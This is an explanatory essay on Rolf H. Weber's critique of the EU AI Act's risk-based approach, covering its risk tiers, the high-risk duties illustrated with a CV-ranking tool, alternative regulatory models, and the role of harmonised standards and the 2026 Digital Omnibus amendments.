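# Rolf H. Weber's assessment of the EU AI Act and its risk-based approach

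## Who Rolf H. Weber is and how the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It places duties on companies and public bodies that develop AI systems or use them professionally. The duties grow with the risk that a given use poses to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which lawyers call a risk-based approach. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal in April 2021. The wording changed a good deal before adoption, so "the proposal" here always means the 2021 text. Legal scholars started commenting on the proposal within months, among them Rolf H. Weber, a law professor in Zurich. Switzerland is outside the EU, but Swiss firms sell into the EU market.

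### Weber and his three texts

Weber is an emeritus professor of business law at the University of Zurich and a practising lawyer. The university's profile, *Rolf H. Weber*, says he held a full chair in civil, business and European law from 1995 to 2016. He also works at the Swiss law firm Bratschi. The firm's text about him in the lawyers' directory Legal 500, *Rolf Weber*, lists him as an expert to the Federal Council, the Swiss government, on its blockchain legislation (the DLT Act). He signed *Rechtsinformatik* (2020), a short history of computing in law, as co-head of the university's centre for information technology, society and law. He spent most of his career on subjects other than AI. The University of Zurich's *Publikationsliste* (2024) runs to more than fifty pages and starts with work on condominium ownership and broadcasting. He later wrote books on internet governance (who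 makes the rules for the internet) and many pieces on soft law and self-regulation. In 2020 he and Simon Henseler, a Zurich lawyer, published an article on regulating algorithms in the EU and Switzerland, which he kept citing in his work on the AI Act. In February 2026 the Swiss online law journal Jusletter IT (2026) published his paper on AI agents.

Weber's assessment of the Act rests mainly on three texts. The earliest is *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, a theoretical article published in the journal *J* on 6 September 2021. He had submitted it twelve weeks after the Commission published its proposal for the Act. Weber first discusses how states and private bodies could share the work of making rules for AI, then takes up non-discrimination, transparency and data protection. He then looks at two European projects, the Commission's proposal and a planned legal instrument of the Council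 of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, which then had 47 member states.

In January 2022 Weber followed with *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an article in the *Zeitschrift für Europarecht* (EuZ), a journal of European law. Its subtitle translates as "regulatory reflections on the how and the what", and he wrote it to work out which regulatory approach would suit Switzerland. He expressly declined to analyse the proposal provision by provision and referred readers to other authors for that, including Angela Müller, whose article opens the same issue.

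The last of the three, *Special Issue: AI and Law* (Weber, 2024), is a three-paragraph preface to a collection of articles that Jusletter IT published on 4 July 2024. Its one substantial opinion is about what kind of legislation Switzerland needs.

The *J* and EuZ articles assess the proposal, because the Act had not yet been adopted. The EU had approved the final text by the time of the editorial, but Weber did not go through it there. Only a comparison with the adopted text can show whether an objection from 2021 or 2022 still applies or the legislators have since dealt with it.

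### From the proposal to the adopted Act

In his 2021 article, Weber traces the Commission's work on the AI Act back to 2018, when it appointed a group of experts. The group published ethics guidelines in spring 2019. The Commission then published a white paper with policy options in February 2020 and its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021.

Parliament and the Council, the two EU institutions that pass laws, then needed more than two and a half years to agree. According to Rohrßen (2024) in *KI & CE*, they reached a political deal in December 2023, Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, linguistic corrections followed on 19 April, and the Council gave its approval on 21 May. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, according to a guide for Swiss users by the Bern arts university HKB (2025). Verch (2024), in an overview published on 11 July,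 explained that the rules would apply in stages over three years.

The legislators made several additions on the way:

- They wrote a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems.
- They raised the number of banned practices from four to eight. One of the new bans covers emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.
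- They let some systems out of the high-risk tier, although their use appears on the Act's list, where the system poses no significant risk.
- They obliged some professional users, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system.
- They gave people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on a high-risk system.

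### The four tiers

The basic sorting stayed in place through all of this. In *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU*, Müller (2022) distinguished four categories in the proposal, using labels from the Commission's explanatory material: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. She led the policy team at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making.

The Act mostly classifies uses rather than techniques, so face recognition can fall into almost any risk category. The Act imposes hardly any duties for a phone that checks its owner's face before unlocking. A system that identifies strangers in recorded footage is high-risk. The Act forbids live identification of passers-by for the police, with a few exceptions.

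The AI Act bans systems that pose an **unacceptable risk**. The standard example is social scoring, in which an authority rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour over time, and those with low scores suffer disadvantages that are disproportionate or unrelated to the original behaviour. The proposal banned this only for public authorities, and the adopted Act extends the ban to private bodies. The proposal also banned subliminal manipulation that can cause harm, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. Müller noted that the proposal prohibited both selling and using systems for the first three practices, but only the use of systems for live biometric identification. It also allowed exceptions to this last ban, for instance in the pursuit of serious crimes.

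Most of the Act's text covers the **high-risk** tier, which includes programs that rank job applications. These systems may enter the EU market only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

**Limited-risk** systems are subject to disclosure duties. A company that runs a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious from the context. Similar duties cover deepfakes, which are manipulated or generated images, sound or video that pass for real. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk requirements, so the tiers are less separate than the usual pyramid diagram suggests.

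**Minimal risk** covers all other systems, such as spam filters. Müller pointed out that this category is only implicit, because the proposal contained no binding requirements for such systems. The proposal instead encouraged their makers to sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This happens when the AI is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already covers and requires an outside body to inspect. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device is a typical case. Weber calls these "embedded" systems.

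A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and the administration of justice together with democratic processes. Weber calls these "stand-alone" systems. The program that ranks job applications is classified this way because there is no product-safety law for recruitment software to which the Act could attach. The Commission may amend the list, within limits, without sending the whole Act back through Parliament and the Council.

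### Who has to do what

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system professionally. The proposal called this party the "user", which was easy to confuse with ordinary people who use a system privately, whom the definition excludes. If a software company sells its ranking program to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both. Deployers have lighter duties: they must follow the provider's instructions, ensure human oversight and watch for risks during use. A firm outside the EU can also be a provider or deployer under the Act if its system, or the system's output, is used in the EU.

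The job applicant is neither provider nor deployer. Müller observed that the proposal gave no direct rights to the people a system affects. The adopted Act partly fills that gap with a right to an explanation.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For most systems on the Annex III list, the provider does this itself. It compares the system and its documentation with the requirements, signs a declaration that they match, attaches the CE marking and enters the system in an EU-wide database. Afterwards, it must keep monitoring how the system performs, and any substantial change requires a new assessment.

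Outside inspectors, called "notified bodies", play a smaller part. They are typically private certification companies that a national authority approves and supervises. Müller found that, among stand-alone systems, the proposal gave notified bodies a role only in biometric identification. When AI is inside a regulated product, the inspection that the product already needs also covers the AI, so a medical device does not go through two separate procedures.

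The requirements are general. The Act demands, for instance, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too vague for an engineer to test a system against. Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it has to prove compliance by other means.

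### A design from product-safety law

When the AI Act was proposed in 2021, the EU had long regulated machinery, toys and lifts in the same way, under a scheme called the New Legislative Framework. The law sets essential requirements, standards organisations work out the technical detail, and the manufacturer assesses the product and puts the CE marking on it. The lawyer Martina Arioli, in an abstract in Weber's 2024 special issue, describes the adopted Act as following this framework, and Rohrßen calls the Act the product-safety law for artificial intelligence.

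The choice has a constitutional reason. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the proposal relied chiefly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Müller saw the logic of product safety in the proposal's wording and structure. That logic explains why so much of the law deals with manufacturers, markings and market access, even though its aims include protecting fundamental rights.

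### Hard law, soft law and co-regulation

Weber describes the Act in terms from his own field, the theory of regulation. He uses "hard law" to mean treaties, constitutions and statutes, which are made through a formal and often democratic procedure and which the state can enforce. Hard law is also slow to make. In his 2022 article, Weber uses the common term "regulatory lag" for the delay between the arrival of a new technology and the statute that deals with it.

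Weber concedes that the term "soft law" has no generally accepted definition. Some authors use it for the opinions and recommendations of public authorities, such as those of the European Data Protection Board. Others mean rules that the members of a community write for themselves. Weber mentioned both meanings in 2021, and in 2022 he used the term for self-regulation by industries, companies and civil-society associations. Technical standards and ethical guidelines also count as soft law.

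He credits such rules with several strengths. The people who write them know the technology, can finish quickly and at low cost, and can revise the rules when circumstances change. The rules can also apply across national borders. But he sees weaknesses too. Private rule-making can be opaque and can leave out groups that the rules affect. Some firms benefit from rules that others paid to draft. The rules have less democratic legitimacy, and a firm that ignores them may face no sanction.

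A table in *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* contrasts hard law, which is legitimised, top-down, stable and enforceable, with soft law, which is partly legitimised, bottom-up, adaptable and partly enforceable. Weber drew arrows between the columns because he thinks that soft law is moving towards hard law and that the strict division no longer matches reality. He also rejects the common assumption that hard law is of higher quality.

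Co-regulation, which he also calls regulated self-regulation, lies in between. The affected parties write the rules, and the state approves them, supervises compliance or helps to enforce them. For example, a bankers' association might draft rules of conduct that the financial regulator then recognises as a minimum standard. Weber considers such state backing necessary where private rules leave gaps, or where some basic rules are too important to leave to private actors. His examples come from financial, media and internet markets. In the EuZ article, he links the model to the multistakeholder idea from internet governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and academics write the rules together. By these definitions, he classed the proposal as hard law containing some soft-law instruments, such as the voluntary codes of conduct.

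## Weber's objections to the risk classification and the high-risk duties

In section 3.2 of *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, Weber describes the Commission's proposal and then assesses it in three short paragraphs. He accepts that the EU may choose a risk-based approach, but he thinks that a law oriented purely to risk invites over-regulation and that the Commission should have examined other models as well. He raises his narrower doubts, about discrimination, the definition of AI and the bans, almost in passing in the description. He also complains about the choice of an EU regulation as the legal form. A regulation applies directly in every member state, which prevents a patchwork of national laws but takes away more and more of the states' power to legislate on civil law.

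### The duties, applied to a CV-screening tool

Whether the proposal over-regulates depends largely on what it demands of the providers of high-risk systems. Weber lists their duties without an example, but the program that ranks job applications can serve as one. Suppose a software company trains it on ten years of a supermarket chain's hiring records, and it gives each new application a score from 0 to 100. Recruitment appears in Annex III, so the program is high-risk. (Weber's article places the stand-alone uses in Annex II, which is a slip. In the proposal, Annex II listed product-safety laws.) The software company then has the following duties, under article numbers that the adopted Act kept:

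- Risk management (Article 9). The company must work out what could go wrong, reduce those risks, and repeat the exercise for as long as the program is in use. One foreseeable risk is that the program marks down people with gaps in their careers, many of them parents.
- Data governance (Article 10). It must check where its training data come from and whether they suit the purpose. If the chain used to hire mostly men for its warehouses, the program may learn to prefer men.
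- Technical documentation (Article 11). Before selling the program, the company must write up how it works and how it performed in tests, in enough detail for an authority to check compliance.
- Record-keeping (Article 12). The program must log events automatically, so that someone can later trace how a ranking came about.
- Transparency (Article 13). The company must tell the chain what the program is for, how accurate it is and where it tends to fail. Weber calls this duty particularly important.
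- Human oversight (Article 14). Recruiters must be able to understand the scores, notice errors and overrule the program.
- Quality management (Article 17). The company needs written procedures that cover all of the above. Weber expects compliance to run through these systems in practice.

Weber also mentions requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a maximum fine of 6% of a company's yearly turnover. He does not say which duties go too far.

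*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) makes more specific objections, to Articles 10 and 14. Article 10 of the proposal required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which the paper considers incompatible with the statistics behind machine learning. Hiring records, for example, never show how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. Legislators softened this requirement, and the adopted Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

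The objection to human oversight still applies. Kretschmer and colleagues pointed out that people react slowly and cannot check every output of a large system. For example, a recruiter who reads only the twenty highest-ranked applications will miss a good candidate ranked 300th.

### The over-regulation argument

Weber cites the proposal's length as his evidence of over-regulation. In his EuZ article, he added that its more than 100 pages contain many detailed rules that are not always easy to implement. In his 2024 editorial, he saw no need for a Swiss law "of over 100 pages".

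The proposal's length alone proves little about the risk-based approach. Many of its provisions are addressed to authorities and inspection bodies, and a company that makes spam filters can ignore nearly all of them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Weber names as an example of a different model, fills 88 pages of the Official Journal. Weber also writes in his 2022 article that horizontal regulation, one set of rules for all sectors, regularly has to be very dense. If so, the proposal was long because it covered every industry, and a horizontal law based on rights or liability might have been just as long.

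A better test is whether the duties fall on systems that pose little risk. This could easily happen under the proposal, because any system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, however minor its role. Article 6(3) of the adopted Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must also meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

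A program that only converts CVs into a uniform layout would probably qualify for the exemption. The ranking program would not qualify, because it scores applicants on their personal data, which is profiling, and the exemption never covers systems that profile people. A provider that qualifies still has to document its reasoning and register the system. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems* describes the 2026 draft as the clearest sign so far of how regulators will read the article.

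Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, does not think the exemption solves the problem. In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that the Act presumes a tool is dangerous because of the sector it is used in, and that the provider then has to show otherwise. His examples are tools that find duplicates in datasets or improve the language of a text. CCIA Europe, an industry association, supported the paper.

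Ebers agrees with Weber that the Act over-regulates, but while Weber blames its focus on risk, Ebers supports risk-based regulation and complains that the Act does not follow it consistently. In his view, the legislators chose the risk categories by political compromise, with little empirical evidence, and gave too little weight to the benefits of AI. He also thinks the Act under-regulates in some areas, for instance by excluding military systems and largely excluding self-driving cars. He would keep the risk-based model and fix much of this through Commission guidelines and amendments to the high-risk list.

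The legislators have since conceded part of the point. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, the European Parliament and Council call the compliance burden "heavier than expected". They attribute this to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states, and don't mention the number of pages. They also admit that the old definition of "safety component" could have stretched the high-risk class beyond what a risk-based approach justifies. They narrowed the definition to exclude software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient to use. According to an independent guide to the amendments, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk duties for Annex III uses are delayed by 16 months. The software company in the example therefore has until December 2027.

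### How the Act measures risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that every part of this definition is open to interpretation. The most obvious reading multiplies the two values for each possible event E and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

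Here P(E) is the probability of the event and s(E) is the severity of the harm. The result depends heavily on what counts as an event. Suppose the ranking program wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand. For a single application, the probability of harm is 0.1%. Over a year with 10,000 applications, the program will almost certainly harm somebody.

The authors found no official method for the calculation, and they worry about "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation keeps its system out of the high-risk tier. For example, a provider that collects little data can report no observed harm and put the probability of harm at zero. Article 6(3) gives providers an incentive to do this, because they decide whether the exemption applies to their own systems.

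Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies an approach that puts severity first. The legislators picked uses that can seriously affect people's rights, and a low probability of harm matters only afterwards, as a possible reason for an exemption. If they are right, some of what Weber calls over-regulation is deliberate, since a system that rarely causes harm still starts out as high-risk if the harm would be grave.

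They also disagree with Ebers about benefits. Ebers wants benefits to be a separate criterion, while they think the Act's exceptions, such as the one that allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons, balance harms against legitimate purposes. The legislators seem to have weighed purposes when they drew up the lists, but the provider of a listed system cannot escape the duties by showing how useful it is. Vargas and De Gregorio lend Ebers some support on the evidence behind the lists, finding that EU risk regulation for digital technology has increasingly relied on constitutional values instead of scientific evidence.

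### Three alternatives to a risk-based law

Weber briefly names three other models that he thinks the Commission should have examined: a rights-oriented model similar to the GDPR, a damages-based approach, and a cost-benefit analysis that looks for the "cheapest cost avoider". He does not explain how they would work for AI. His complaint is fair, though, because the policy options that the Commission compared before it published the proposal differed mainly in how many systems they covered and whether the rules were binding.

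A rights-oriented law starts from the person affected by a decision. Under the GDPR, people can ask what data a company holds about them, and a company may leave decisions with serious effects entirely to a machine only in exceptional cases. A rejected applicant could demand that a human review the application, and could take the matter to an authority or a court, regardless of the program's risk tier.

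Leufer and Hidvegi, who have both worked for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, also compare the Act unfavourably with the GDPR in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (UCLA Law Review, online edition, 2024). They argue that moving away from a rights-based model undermines the Act's ability to protect human rights. Weber points to the same alternative, but he worries about too much regulation rather than too little protection. Ebers also doubts that a scale of risks suits fundamental rights, because an action either violates a right or does not.

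The contrast with the GDPR is easy to overstate, however. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that rights in both the GDPR and the AI Act work in practice as tools for managing risks and balancing interests. Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, traces the EU's interest in risk-based duties for digital technology to the debates that preceded the GDPR. Weber mentions one such duty, the data protection impact assessment, which a company must carry out only if its processing could create substantial risks. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR in force, so the rejected applicant keeps their GDPR rights.

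A damages-based law would let the company sell its program without prior checks but make it pay for any harm the program causes, which is supposed to make the company careful. Kretschmer and colleagues favour this model and would divide liability between developers and deployers according to where the harm comes from. They expect that firms would then have to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it after a breach.

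The CV example shows the weakness of this model. An applicant who receives a standard rejection letter will rarely learn that a program was at fault, let alone be able to prove it, so the company is unlikely to be sued and has little reason to be careful. Weber notes that the proposal deliberately left liability to a separate law. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

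The third model, from the economics of accident law, places the duty on the cheapest cost avoider, meaning whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a thorough bias test costs the software company €20,000, while each of its 50 customers would have to spend €5,000 to find the same flaw, or €250,000 in total. The duty then belongs with the company, provided that the harm avoided exceeds €20,000. If the bias arises only because one customer retrains the program on its own records, that customer may be the cheaper avoider.

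Weber again used similar reasoning in 2022, when he wrote about liability. He asked which party in the supply chain can best answer for a given risk. This is usually the manufacturer, who can program carefully, but the manufacturer loses control when a system keeps learning after the sale.

The Act already follows part of this logic. According to Kretschmer and colleagues, the EU generally aimed to give each duty to the actor best placed to deal with the risk, so providers answer for development and deployers for use. A full cost-benefit test would be harder to add because it needs a price for every harm. Gasiola and colleagues report that the Commission said it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in monetary terms.

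### Non-discrimination

Weber finds it surprising that the proposal does not expressly lay down the principle of non-discrimination. Earlier in the article, he gives two reasons for wanting it there. Constitutional bans on discrimination generally bind the state and not private companies, and indirect discrimination is hard to detect because the criterion looks neutral and only its effects are unequal. A typical case is marking people down for career gaps.

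In employment, the omission matters less than it might seem because other EU laws already prohibit private employers from discriminating based on sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. Those laws apply whether a person or a program sorts the applications. The proposal's Article 10 also required providers to examine their data for possible biases.

The adopted Article 10 is more explicit. Providers such as the software company must look for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article does not newly ban discrimination, so Weber's observation remains formally correct.

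Such a search needs sensitive data, because the company cannot easily tell whether its scores disadvantage an ethnic minority unless it knows which applicants belong to one. Data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added Article 4a, which extended the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The supermarket chain may therefore also use such data to check for bias, if this is strictly necessary and it observes the safeguards.

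Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a duty that the legislators added. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people this could affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. The duty covers only public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses AI to rank job applications therefore has to make the assessment, while a supermarket chain that does the same does not, although the risk of discrimination is much the same.

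### The definition of AI

The proposal defined an AI system as software developed with one or more of the techniques listed in Annex I, which included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches. The Commission wanted the definition to be technology-neutral, so that it would not depend on a particular technique and become outdated. Weber doubted that it would succeed, because the proposal treated embedded and stand-alone systems differently. This reason is not very convincing, since that distinction concerns where a system is used rather than how it works. The list of techniques was a better reason for doubt.

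The legislators dropped the list, and the adopted Act covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Ebers now makes the opposite complaint, that the definition is so broad it covers nearly all software, and he thinks it unfair to burden predictable programs as heavily as machine learning. That probably goes too far. The European Commission stresses on its page *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* that not every automated decision-making system falls under the Act. A simple filter that applies a rule written by a recruiter, such as rejecting applicants without a driving licence, should fall outside it.

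### Bans that outlast the risk

In 2021 Weber warned that prohibited practices would stay banned even if later technology could minimise their risks. In 2022 he argued that a ban, because it removes products from the market altogether, is justified in principle only if the safety risks are so great that no precautions could adequately reduce them. Otherwise, the state can set conditions for admitting the products to the market. His possible candidates for a ban include facial recognition for mass surveillance in public places and social scoring that controls access to basic services.

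His warning makes sense where the danger comes from errors that engineers can fix, but not for some of the banned practices. A social scoring system with perfect data would still punish people in one area of life for their behaviour in another, and more accurate facial recognition makes mass surveillance more effective. The procedure for amending the Act does give him some support, because the Commission can take a use off the high-risk list by itself, but Parliament and the Council have to change the law to lift a ban.

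The Commission must regularly review the bans in Article 5, and the Act's first amendment added to them. Since July 2026 they have covered AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers may not sell systems made for this purpose. They also may not sell systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material, unless they have taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. This second rule comes close to what Weber asked for, because a provider that reduces the risk far enough may keep its system on the market.

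In the EuZ article, Weber also objects to the ban on manipulation. He calls its wording very open and not targeted enough, and advises Switzerland against copying it, but he does not say which words he means. The proposal prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and are likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The adopted version narrows the ban by requiring the harm to be significant, but widens it to cover deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, and techniques that distort behaviour even if that was not the intention. Companies still have to judge when influence becomes distortion, so the wording is hardly less open than before.

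### Transparency and trade secrets

Weber supports transparency but sees a conflict with AI developers' interest in keeping their methods secret. In both articles he calls for balancing these interests, and in the 2022 article he adds that the balance depends on the circumstances of the case. He reports that the prevailing view in data protection law is that companies must disclose the basic assumptions of an algorithm but not the algorithm itself. He also cautions that more information does not always help, because many people do not read it or cannot understand it.

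The Act eases the conflict by giving different people different information. The supermarket chain receives instructions and performance figures under Article 13, which the software company can provide without revealing its code. Authorities can see far more but must keep it confidential. The rejected applicant can ask the chain to explain what role the program played and what the main elements of the decision were. Secrecy can still limit this explanation, because if the chain knows only what the software company chose to put in the instructions, it may be unable to say why this applicant scored 41.

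## How much the Act leaves to standards, codes and self-assessment

At the end of his assessment of the proposed Act in *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, Weber questions whether a law on AI should leave so little room for co-regulation and self-regulation. He thinks a combination of regulatory models is the most promising way forward, and warns that dense regulation could put private innovators in "overly tight clothes".

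### Why Weber wants the affected parties at the table

Part of Weber's argument in his 2022 article is that state law lags behind fast-moving technology, which therefore needs other rules alongside state law.

In the 2021 article, Weber relies more on the drafters' knowledge of the technology and on acceptance of the rules. He expects companies and other groups to regard a rule as legitimate and follow it when they negotiate it themselves. They also have a reason to keep consulting each other. The state could then limit itself to problems that private actors fail to solve.

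Weber concedes that private rules have drawbacks, including weak democratic legitimacy, opaque drafting, free riders and poor enforcement, and he wants the state to step in where such rules fall short. He also praises a Council of Europe study which concluded that ethics guidelines cannot replace binding law.

Weber's argument works best for those who take part in the drafting. A software company that helped design a test for bias will probably run it, but the test may not protect job applicants. Weber tries to address this problem by requiring that all affected groups, including civil society, take part. That is a demanding condition, and he gives no example of an AI rule that has met it.

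### Codes of conduct and sandboxes

Weber names the voluntary code of conduct, for systems outside the high-risk tier, as the proposal's soft-law instrument. Individual providers could write such codes, but he thinks industry associations are more likely to. He objects that following a code would not relieve a provider of its general compliance and risk-management duties, and he contrasts this with codes under Article 40 of the GDPR.

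The contrast between codes under the GDPR and under the proposed AI Act is smaller than Weber suggests. Under the GDPR, a company can cite its adherence to an approved code as evidence that it complies with the law, but it still has to comply. The proposal imposed so few duties on makers of products like spam filters that a code could hardly have relieved them of any. These codes are weak because companies gain little by signing them.

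Weber is more favourable towards regulatory sandboxes, which let a company test a new technology for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Financial regulators already used them, and he writes that they had proved their worth with new technologies.

The legislators went further in this direction. The adopted Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists August 2027 as the deadline. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also allows the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to run an EU-level sandbox, with priority access for small and medium-sized firms.

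In a sandbox, the software company from the earlier example could try its ranking program on real applications, following a plan agreed with the authority. If it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage. It has no say in the Act's requirements and must still meet all of them before it sells the program.

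### From the legal requirement to the CE mark

Companies have more influence through harmonised standards. Weber's account of the proposal mentions conformity assessments but not these standards. Article 17, which requires a quality management system, is a useful example because the first AI standard to complete the process covers it.

1. **The law sets the requirement.** Article 17 says that the software company needs written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. It does not say in detail what good procedures look like.
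2. **The Commission requests a standard.** In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards on high-risk systems. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text, and national standards bodies and other stakeholders can comment on it during an enquiry.
3. **The Commission reviews the result.** According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the Act before submitting it for reference in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the reference for the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026.
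4. **The company applies the standard and checks itself.** If it follows EN 18286, authorities presume that it meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. The company must also examine its technical documentation against the other requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and confirm that it developed the program as documented.
5. **The company signs and marks.** It signs a declaration of conformity, adds a CE marking (a digital one, for software) and registers the program.

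Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider itself uses the CE marking to indicate conformity. No authority needs to have looked at the ranking program before the supermarket chain starts using it. Authorities can demand the documentation afterwards, and breaches of the high-risk duties can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

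Whether an outside body must take part depends on the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as ranking job applications | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as identifying strangers in recorded footage | The provider may do it if it fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications; otherwise a notified body must |
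| AI in a regulated product, such as diagnostic software | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

Standards also affect who checks a system. A maker of biometric systems can avoid an outside inspection only if there are standards for it to follow. For regulated products, the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 clarify that a high-risk classification does not automatically make an outside inspection compulsory. Where the product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so.

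### What remains of the complaint

This procedure fits Weber's own definition of co-regulation. Private organisations write the detailed rules, the state recognises them, and public authorities supervise the companies that use them. It also avoids one of the drawbacks he concedes, because a provider that does not meet the legal requirements faces a fine even though the standard is voluntary. His criticism that the proposal leaves too little room for co-regulation is therefore too broad.

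Under the Act, standards bodies can decide how a company meets a requirement, but they cannot remove the requirement or take a use off the high-risk list. A good standard therefore does not help companies that consider the list too long. In Weber's own examples of co-regulation, such as financial markets, the industry can decide more of the substance of the rules.

Standards may also settle too much. A standard on bias may have to specify how far the selection rates of men and women can differ before a provider must act. Engineering alone cannot answer that question, unlike the question of how much weight a lift cable must bear. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making would take place in standardisation. Weber cites their article to support combining regulatory models, but it is at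 least as much a warning about how the combination might turn out.

The drafting of the AI standards supports Weber's concern about opacity. The European Commission (2025) wrote in a letter that CEN and CENELEC are private-law bodies, that it is not responsible for what they produce, and that it can only endorse or refuse a finished standard. It also said that JTC 21 shares its minutes and list of participants only with participants, as the European Ombudsman noted while investigating a complaint from a non-governmental organisation.

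The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints against EU institutions, decided the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work, and she noted that it is trying to involve civil society more. But she suggested ways it could push for more transparent procedures.

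In his 2021 article, Weber asks who may set the rules in any regulation and in whose interest. He did not apply these criteria to the standards bodies, but applying them suggests that the Act's weak point is who takes part in co-regulation rather than how much of it there is.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The standards have also been slow, which casts doubt on the claim that affected parties can write rules faster than the state. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. As of October 2026, the European Parliament counted one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still under development. The first standard took about 41 months from the Commission's request, while the Act took just under 39 months from proposal to publication.

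The comparison is a little unfair to Weber, because harmonised standards are an unusually formal kind of soft law. They go through national standards bodies and a Commission review, and they have to fit a statute that was still changing when the work began. Even so, Weber recommends this kind of state-backed private rule-making, and the state backing is partly why it is slow.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) tried to speed up AI standards by allowing them to skip the final formal vote if the enquiry ends positively. The organisations called this an "exceptional and temporary measure". When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry go into the next version of the standard instead of the current one, so a flaw found in the draft may be published before it is fixed.

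The legislators gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

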